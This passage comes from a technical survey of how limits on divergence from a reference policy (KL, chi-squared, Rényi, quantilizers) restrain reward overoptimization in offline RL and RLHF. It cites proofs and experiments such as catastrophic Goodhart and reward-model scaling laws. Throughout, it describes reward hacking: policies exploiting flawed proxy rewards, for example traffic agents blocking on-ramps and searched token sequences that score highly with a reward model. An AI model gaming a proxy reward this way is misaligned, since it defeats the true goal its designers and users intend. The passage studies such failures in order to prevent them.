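This corresponds to penalizing both divergences. The chi-squared part provides the pessimism. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which DPO needs in order to work without a separate reward model. Like the algorithm that Jin and colleagues analysed, $\chi$PO is provably competitive with any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the logistic formula used to fit reward models, and that the language model can represent the ideal policy. It also needs a suitable $\beta$, whose best value depends on quantities the designers don't know. If preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm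 can achieve this kind of guarantee.

Huang and colleagues compared $\chi$PO with DPO on the Reddit summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues, using a model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged how often the summaries beat a baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
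| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, $\chi$PO performs about as well as DPO, given the variation between runs, but a bad setting does much less damage. With a tenth of the usual penalty, DPO's summaries almost never win, while $\chi$PO's still win about half the time. This is partly because the same $\beta$ means a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO, which kept its policies much closer to the reference. $\chi$PO can still overoptimize, and its win rate at $\beta = 0.05$ also fell after four passes.

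### What the pessimism is about

Most of these guarantees assume that the recorded reward is correct. Jin and colleagues explicitly require the dataset's rewards and outcomes to come from the real decision problem. CQL's theorems allow for noise in the rewards, but not for rewards that measure the wrong thing. The remaining uncertainty is about what will happen after an action that is rare in the data.

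The 2016 proposal was about uncertainty in the goal, which can remain even when every label is right. Huang and colleagues come closer to this because their pessimism concerns a reward learned from comparisons. But they assume the comparisons reflect the true reward, so more comparisons make the learned reward more accurate and justify a smaller penalty.

In the earlier example, a dose lowers blood pressure but damages the kidneys, and the hospital records only blood pressure. With four patients, an allowance of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.5, which may be enough to keep the hospital from using the dose. With a million patients, the allowance is 0.001, and a pessimistic learner confidently recommends the dose. The added data establish how the dose affects blood pressure, but they don't show whether blood pressure was the right goal.

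### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism can still protect against a wrong reward if the dataset reflects what people want. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random values, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents across all their experiments.

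ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, often trained the hopping robot to hop well with each of the three kinds of wrong reward. Its policies often beat both the behaviour policy and imitation, and occasionally beat policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

A small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid illustrates the explanation. Recordings stopped early when the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm assigns the lowest value to whatever the data don't cover, including anything after a recording stops early. A path into the lava therefore gets a very low estimated value even if every reward is zero. The algorithm that Jin and colleagues analysed reached the key with each of the wrong rewards, while plain imitation failed.

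Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the recorded reward subject to staying within the data for the whole task. This constraint is stricter than checking one action at a time, because it also rules out a familiar action that later leads somewhere unfamiliar. If every way of staying within the data is good, the dataset has what they call *positive data bias*, and even a badly wrong reward does little harm. The hopping robot's data have this bias because recordings end when the robot falls, so long recordings are mostly good.

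This is the best evidence so far that the boundary of the examples can rule out dangers nobody listed, as Yudkowsky hoped. These agents avoided falling, although nobody told them it was bad, because the data contained little of what follows a fall. Five safe burritos were meant to rule out unlisted poisons in much the same way.

But this protection against wrong rewards works only with certain kinds of data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs. Most policies trained on wrong rewards there did no better than the behaviour policy or imitation. When the data mixed expert and mediocre running, results got worse as the reward moved further from the true one. Datasets from many different policies also gave less protection, because they offer more ways to stay within the data. The algorithm also matters, since CQL failed almost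 completely with wrong rewards on the walking robot.

More varied data usually help offline learning, because they may contain better actions to copy. Li and colleagues point out that variety can hurt when the reward is unreliable. They also warn that a dataset can be biased against the behaviour the user intends, in which case even the correct reward may not produce it.

Designers can sometimes create a helpful bias in the training data. In simulated safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step labelled unsafe and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. This worked about as well as the best specialized safety methods, except on one group of tasks where other methods also struggled. However, someone has to label the unsafe steps first, which is work that a conservative concept was supposed to reduce.

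### Lowering the scores of optimized designs

In this literature, the problem most similar to the burrito problem arises in systems that design things. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, consider a dataset of past designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, each with a measured score. The usual method fits a neural network to the scores, then adjusts a design step by step to raise its predicted score. This tends to produce a design whose score the network overestimates. On the task of designing a four-legged robot's body, this method scored 0.293, while the best design in the dataset scored 0.565.

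A *conservative objective model* applies CQL's idea to a model that predicts designs' scores. During training, the system starts from known designs and takes 50 steps toward higher predicted scores. The training objective pushes down the predicted scores of the designs it reaches and pushes up those of designs in the dataset, while still fitting the measured scores. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how smoothly scores vary, a strong enough push keeps the model from overrating, on average, the designs this search finds.

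The system finds the designs that its own model scores highest and lowers their scores, whether or not they are any good. Nobody has to label strange objects, as they would in the adversarial training that Taylor and colleagues considered. If the system lowers the scores too much, everything outside the dataset scores low and the search can't leave the known designs, which is the same problem the screwdriver maker has with the narrowest possible rule.

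Across seven design tasks, the method's normalized score averaged 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method and 0.750 for the plain one. It was the only method to improve on the best known design in every task. On a DNA-binding task, the plain method did slightly better, at 0.977 against 0.945. These scores count only the best of 128 proposed designs. That makes sense when a laboratory can test them all and keep one, but the scores don't show how bad the other designs are, which would matter a great deal if every design were used.

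Conservative objective models treat measured scores as correct, so if a laboratory measures only how brightly a protein glows, nothing in the method penalizes a toxic one. The proof also depends on how far the system searches. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of steps to find the final design as they used in training, so the search stays where they have lowered the model's scores. Performance held up in their tests when the search ran longer, but the guarantee doesn't extend to an optimizer that can search much further than the one used in training, which is the kind of optimizer that the fourth requirement, holding under strong optimization, was about.

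## How strongly each limit restrains rare behaviour

If an optimizer finds a harmful output that the proxy reward overrates, a limit on departure from the reference policy restricts how often the trained policy can produce it. The strength of that restriction depends on what the limit measures. KL divergence averages the log of the probability ratio between the two policies, and the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. A third kind of limit caps the ratio for every output.

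In this example, the reference policy produces the harmful output one time in a million, and the limit is 10 nats. The figures are the same for a class of harmful outputs whose probabilities add up to one in a million.

### One scale for three limits

The three measures are on different scales, but each corresponds to a member of one family, the *Rényi divergences*. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use this family to compare limits for RLHF. The divergence of order $\alpha$ is

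$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

At order $\alpha = 2$, the Rényi divergence is the log of the average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi$, which equals $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the quantity inside the average is approximately $1 + (\alpha - 1)\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the divergence approaches the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the largest ratio dominates the average, and the divergence approaches the log of that ratio.

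All three divergences are measured in nats, so the same limit of 10 nats can apply to each. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, and KL is the order-1 case, so a policy within 10 nats at order 2 also has a KL divergence of at most 10 nats. However, a policy that meets the KL limit can far exceed 10 nats at order 2.

### Ten nats and a one-in-a-million output

Let $p = 10^{-6}$ be the harmful output's reference probability and $s$ its probability under the trained policy. For any given $s$, the policy uses the least of its budget if it scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor. If the proxy reward rates the harmful output highest and all others equally, an ideal optimizer will do this and use the whole budget.

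Under a KL limit, the largest possible $s$ solves

$$s \ln \frac{s}{p} + (1 - s) \ln \frac{1 - s}{1 - p} = 10$$

At $s = 0.763$ the two terms are about 10.34 and −0.34, so the policy can produce the harmful output 76% of the time.

At order 2, the average ratio can be at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, which is a chi-squared divergence of about 22,025:

$$\frac{s^2}{p} + \frac{(1 - s)^2}{1 - p} = 22{,}026$$

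The second term is less than 1, so $s \approx \sqrt{22{,}026 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 0.148$, or 15%.

Under the largest-ratio limit, no output can become more than 22,026 times as likely, so the probability of the harmful output can reach at most 2.2%.

The gap widens quickly for rarer outputs:

| Reference probability | Most under KL | Most at order 2 | Most under largest-ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
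| One in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.0000022% |

If the harmful output becomes a million times rarer in the reference policy, the maximum probability that a KL limit allows for it only halves. The maximum under an order-2 Rényi limit falls by a factor of a thousand, the square root of a million, and the maximum under a limit on the largest probability ratio falls by a factor of a million.

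KL is especially lenient about outputs that the policy produces only occasionally. If the policy produces the one-in-a-million output 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, compared with 4.6 nats at order 2 and 9.2 nats under the largest-ratio measure. A designer who saw a KL divergence of 0.08 would probably think that training had barely changed the model.

For a policy that always produces the harmful output, all three divergences equal $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats. A budget of 14 nats therefore rules out nothing in this example under any of them. The overoptimized policy that produced the gymnastics summary had a KL divergence of about 250 nats, far above the range in which any of these limits would have restrained it.

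The contrast is similar when designers subtract a penalty instead of enforcing a budget. If rewards span a range of $R$, the KL optimum can multiply an output's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Huang and colleagues prove that the factor is at most about $1 + R/\beta$ under the penalty used in $\chi$PO, which adds chi-squared to KL. With a reward of 5 and $\beta = 1/4$, the KL optimum produced a one-in-a-million output 99.8% of the time. Under the $\chi$PO penalty, the ratio $\rho$ of that output's probability to its reference probability solves $\rho + \ln \rho \approx 21$, so $\rho$ is about 18 and the output's probability is 0.0018%. A designer could still undo this protection, but would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.00001 to raise the output's probability to one half.

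### Quantilizers

Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a Rényi limit of any order above 1. When the limit binds, the policy multiplies each output's reference probability by an amount proportional to

$$\max(r(y) - t,\ 0)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where $t$ is a threshold that depends on the budget. At order 2, the factor rises in a straight line above the threshold. As the order grows, the exponent approaches zero and the factor becomes the same for every output above the threshold. The policy then samples from the reference policy's best-scoring outputs in their original proportions, which makes it a quantilizer.

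Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to perform them. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and samples from what remains. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it chooses the highest-scoring action in the distribution.

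Each action above the cutoff has its probability divided by $q$, and each action below it gets zero. An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. The actions at or above the cutoff have a total reference probability of at least $q$, so the leftover can't exceed that action's own probability divided by $q$. Every action therefore satisfies

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}$$

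Now let $c(a)$ be a hidden cost that the proxy reward leaves out. If no cost is negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\, c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer can have at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This holds for any cost function, even one the designers don't know. In nats, the largest-ratio limit is $\ln(1/q)$, which is 2.3 for $q = 0.1$. That limit keeps the probability of the harmful output below one in 100,000, while a KL limit of 2.3 nats would let it reach 20%.

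Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy makes some action 50 times as likely as the base distribution does, and the whole hidden cost falls on that action, the expected cost is 50 times as high. Among all strategies with the same limit on how many times they can multiply any action's probability, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward.

The designer still has to choose $q$. Suppose the base distribution has an average proxy reward of 5 and a hidden harm of 0.1, and the top 10% and top 1% of actions have average proxy rewards of 8 and 9. The guaranteed true reward is $5 - 0.1 = 4.9$ for imitation, $8 - 1 = 7$ for $q = 0.1$ and $9 - 10 = -1$ for $q = 0.01$. Moderate selection has the best guarantee here, but imitation would if the proxy reward rose more slowly as $q$ fell.

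A *best-of-n* policy, which writes $n$ drafts and returns the one with the highest score, has a similar cap. If each draft has probability $p$ of being the harmful output, the policy returns that output with probability at most $np$, because it can only return one of its drafts. Ten drafts therefore raise the probability of any output at most 10-fold.

### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The proof only works if costs are never negative. Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to action A, which has a hidden cost of 10, and action B, which has a hidden benefit of 10. The average hidden cost is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer that prefers A always takes A, so its average hidden cost is 10, although the formula gives a limit of $0/0.5 = 0$.

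This could happen to a system that learns from hospital records. Handwashing protects patients, but if doctors do it routinely and the reward counts only the number of patients they treat, the best-scoring records may be the ones where they skipped it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended Taylor's bound to this problem. If the average hidden cost under the base distribution is at most $k$ and no action has a hidden benefit above $b$, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most

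$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1 - q}{q}\, b$$

With $q = 0.5$, $k = 0$ and $b = 10$, the limit is 10, which the example reaches exactly. If hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. If costs have a ceiling but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization, never from quantilizing.

Carey also points out a problem with algorithms that choose a single action by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and imitation. When actions are continuous, the base distribution gives any exact action zero probability, so the largest ratio is infinite and the hidden cost has no limit. TD3+BC, which chooses one action for each situation, is such an algorithm. Staying near recorded actions on average does not give it a quantilizer's guarantee, though it may still perform well.

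The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If people cause a certain harm 5% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause it up to 50% of the time. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly when typical actions in the base distribution have very high or very low expected utility.

A quantilizer restrains rare behaviour less when it is applied to each step of a plan than when it is applied once to the whole plan. Suppose a harmful plan takes six steps, each of which the reference policy takes 10% of the time, so it completes the plan once in a million attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action at most ten times as likely, so a system that applies one to each step may take all six steps every time. Applied once to whole plans, the quantilizer would complete this one at most once in 100,000 attempts. Even that can be too often for a widely used system, since a million uses would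 produce up to 10 completed plans on average, compared with one under the reference policy.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a version of quantilisation for longer tasks, in which the agent chooses randomly among the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. If there are $N$ such states, and the observed reward is wrong in $m$ of them, the agent's long-run average true reward is at least $(1 - m/N)\,\delta$. For example, if 1,000 states have an observed reward of at least 0.8 and 100 of them are corrupt, the bound is 0.72. An agent that maximises observed reward may instead settle in a corrupt state and earn no true reward. The guarantee is weak when the agent can spend little time in high-reward states, and it requires corrupt states to be uncommon among those with high observed reward.

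Carey tested quantilizers on three games by training networks to imitate the best-scoring recordings of human play. In a mountain-driving game, the proxy reward was distance to the right, and in a hopping task it was how far the robot leaned forward. In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three, and the quantilizers did better on the true reward. But they rarely beat plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly did in the hopping task, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, which also had the fewest recordings. A quantilizer trained on the top tenth of its 380 games had only 38 to learn from.

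### Large rewards at almost no KL cost

In the one-in-a-million example, the reward determines which output to favour, but the size of the reward doesn't matter. If some outputs have extremely high scores, a policy can greatly raise its average reward by producing them very occasionally, which is the kind of change KL restrains least.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

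$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\, P(U > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

A distribution is *light-tailed* if it is not heavy-tailed. The normal distribution is one example, while power laws, which describe the sizes of many financial gains and losses, are heavy-tailed.

Their first theorem says that if $P_0$ is any heavy-tailed distribution of reward, then for every target $M$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is another distribution $P$ with

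$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] > M \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) < \epsilon$$

To prove it, they raise the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$ and scale down everything else. The average reward rises by at least about $c$, because a reward above $t$ now arrives with probability $c/t$. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{1}{P_0(U > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the cost approaches zero as $t$ grows.

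The table below compares an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, with a power-law tail, $t^{-3}$, for $c = 10$. In every row, the policy's average reward rises by at least about 10. KL divergences are in nats.

| Threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, exponential tail | KL, power law | Order 2, power law | Largest ratio, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
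| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 29.9 |

With the exponential tail, the policy gains nothing by shifting toward rarer and higher rewards, because the KL divergence stays near 10 nats. With the power law, the KL divergence almost vanishes. The order-2 divergence and the largest-ratio measure rise instead, so limits on them push the policy away from extreme scores.

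By the second theorem, if $P_0$ is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain in reward shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, so a divergence of 10 nats allows a gain of at most about 4.5 standard deviations. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that the tails of the reward under the reference policy limit how much alignment training can improve the reward.

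The third theorem extends the first to language models, which add one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its score, then work out the token probabilities that would produce the new distribution. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions of text then equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of reward. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can therefore reach any average proxy reward, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the reference below any positive limit, however small.

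By the second theorem, if the true reward $V$ is light-tailed and the KL divergence is close to zero, the average of $V$ can't be much above its level in the reference policy. The proxy reward then grows without limit without a meaningful gain in the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The result only rules out improvement, although its name may suggest active harm. Harm is possible if the hidden cost is itself heavy-tailed, because the first theorem applies to costs as well as rewards. A policy could then have an enormous expected cost with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. A quantilizer's expected cost would still be at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's.

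### Light-tailed errors

The fourth theorem gives conditions under which optimization works. Suppose $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and $U$ has a continuous distribution. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimal policy with a KL penalty of $\beta$, then

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0^+} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[V] = \infty$$

Suppose the true reward $V$ and the proxy's error $X$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The optimal policy reweights outputs by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, which factors into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. This shifts the mean of $V$ to $1/\beta$ and the mean of $X$ to $4/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy is 10 nats from the reference, the proxy reward has risen by 10, and the true reward has risen by 2. Most of the apparent gain is error, but the true reward keeps rising as the penalty shrinks.

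In this theorem, a weaker KL penalty gives a better result, so the theorem doesn't show that the penalty protects against errors in the reward. The good result comes from the kind of error in the reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has with imperfect rewards.

They then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal for the Pythia model and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, but were consistent with a light tail.

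Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. If a policy output the best one 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These sequences were too improbable, and their scores too modest, to produce catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and other reward models may have different tails.

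### Dependence and bounded rewards

The optimistic theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this is false in practice. Responses often exploit a reward model by being bad in some way, as the overoptimized summaries did. They suggest that this dependence between error and true reward explains why overoptimization occurs even though the reward models they tested seem to have light tails.

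Selecting for high proxy scores can fail to improve quality even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, $V$ has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, so selecting for them brings the average of $V$ back to zero.

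Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more generally, modelling optimization as selecting cases whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold $m$. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the average true reward among the selected cases approaches

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

The result assumes that $a$ is larger than $b$, which makes the fraction positive. Light tails alone don't guarantee a positive fraction. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so the true reward falls as the proxy rises.

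In another constructed example, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany low true rewards. The average true reward is 1 before selection and approaches its minimum of zero as $m$ rises. With one choice of settings, selecting for a proxy score above 100 leaves an average true reward of about 0.0001. The average falls faster in this example when the error tail is lighter, because an error of a given size then accompanies an even lower true reward. So when the error depends on the true reward, the weight of the tail alone is not a reliable guide to how selection affects the true reward.

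The true reward might also have a heavy tail. One commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the argument, argued that the error won't be independent of the true reward. The result would then depend mostly on how good the outputs with extreme errors are, and the commenter saw little reason to expect them to be good. A reader replied that the true reward's tail was probably about as heavy as the error's, and that nobody could predict the outcome without independence. Some results are available for the independent case. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), a long-tailed gap between goal and measure makes optimizing the measure useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that when both tails are heavy, the outcome depends on their relative shapes.

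A bounded reward rules out the limiting case, since no output can have an arbitrarily high score. Any real model with a limited response length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are technically bounded already. Kwa and colleagues treat such a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. They also warn against clipping every reward. If designers clip a stock-trading system's large gains and losses, a ruinous loss is penalized no more than a smaller loss that also gets clipped. Bounding the reward also doesn't protect against the one-in-a-million output, which came to dominate the KL-penalized policy with a reward of only 5.

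Training with a heavy-tailed reward need not end in catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that policies with high proxy reward and tiny KL divergence exist, but an optimizer may find others. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, which would allow the true reward to grow too. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely if designers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. They note that the early GPT-2 experiments adjusted the penalty in this way.

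### Limits under a stronger search

Zhang and colleagues show that a Rényi limit of any order above 1 prevents unbounded proxy gains for heavy tails that fall at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$ and $K$. Power laws fall more slowly than this, but simpler arguments cover many of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average reward is at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so an order-2 limit works whenever the variance is finite. Under a largest-ratio limit of $B$ nats, the average of a non-negative reward can grow at most $e^B$-fold, so this limit works whenever the mean is finite.

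Zhang and colleagues also tried these penalties in training. They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true reward. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas with penalties of order 2 to 10 the scores rose and levelled off. The same difference appeared when a policy searched for nonsense token sequences that exploit a reward model. But they used the same coefficient for every order. A higher order never gives a smaller divergence, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger, which may explain some of the improvement.

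The KL limit does worst of the three on the fourth requirement. A better search helps the policy find rare outputs with high scores, and the KL limit lets it produce them often. An order-2 limit restrains the same search much more, though a harmful output's probability still falls only with the square root of its rarity. The largest-ratio limit holds against any search, because its proof doesn't depend on how the policy found the output. But it only limits how often the policy produces a harmful output, while a conservative concept was supposed to exclude that output.

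The largest-ratio limit doesn't ensure that optimization is useful either. Kwa and colleagues also analysed a policy that samples from the reference policy's outputs above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer would then have a higher limit on hidden harm but no more true reward than the reference policy.

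The cap applies equally to excellent outputs. If the reference model would find a brilliant proof once in a billion attempts, a 10-nat cap lets the trained policy produce it at most 0.0022% of the time. Drawing from the top 1/22,026 of the reference model's outputs would also take about 22,026 drafts for each answer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for what it adds, and that any gain in power over the base model brings an equal increase in danger.

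## Whether staying close protects the true objective in training

The limits on rare outputs describe the worst that an ideal optimizer could do. To see what happens to the true reward in actual training, researchers have to measure it many times, and few teams can afford that many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model in place of human judges.

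### Overoptimization curves

Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these labels, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose and then fell, as it had for the overoptimized summarizers, but this time they had enough measurements to fit curves.

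If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the change in gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it, with different values for the two methods. In these two formulas, $\beta$ isn't the penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The curve falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, about 6 nats from the initial policy. The formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts, about 10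 nats away.

Independent random error would only slow the rise in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Policy size mattered much less, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

### How a penalty can act like stopping early

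Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off at a smaller divergence, so stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence would have given the same gold score.

An idealized kind of training shows how this can happen. Suppose each step multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales. After $t$ steps without any penalty, the policy is

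$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta t\, r(y)}$$

This is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with a coefficient of $1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, stopping after 20 steps gives the best policy for a coefficient of 0.5, and stopping after 40 steps gives the best policy for 0.25. Every policy the penalty could produce therefore lies on the path that unpenalized training takes. Real training only approximates this, because a neural network can't change the probability of each response independently.

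A penalty that acts this way is still useful in practice, because a penalized run settles while an unpenalized one keeps drifting until someone stops it. But choosing the coefficient requires knowing where the true reward peaks, just as choosing when to stop does.

At a given divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized runs but the same gold scores, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum version of the paper, Gao (posting as leogao) guessed that this was because a penalized run takes many more steps to reach the same divergence. He was also less confident in the early-stopping result than in the paper's other results. It had held up in some other environments but not with some other training settings.

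Fresh labels may protect the true objective more than a KL penalty does. If a team uses them to retrain the reward model $k$ times over the same total distance $d$, the fitted formula predicts an extra $\beta d \ln k$ of gold score. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested these assumptions.

The same curve describes DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Models relied more on simple features such as length when they were smaller or had smaller KL budgets. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between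 win rate and divergence, but it didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Correlated proxies

Gao's curves summarize experiments and offer no guarantee for a new reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for a condition on the proxy under which staying close provably helps. They start by observing that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. A traffic planner might reward average speed because, with typical human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times.

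Take the situations and actions that a *base policy* visits, which plays the part of the reference policy. Subtract the base policy's average from the true reward and divide by the standard deviation, and call the result $z$. Do the same to the proxy and call it $\tilde z$. The proxy is *$r$-correlated* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\tilde z\, z] = r > 0$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps remained stuck.

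The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. It also excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

Theorem 5.1 bounds the true reward of any policy $\pi$ that stays within what the base policy sometimes does:

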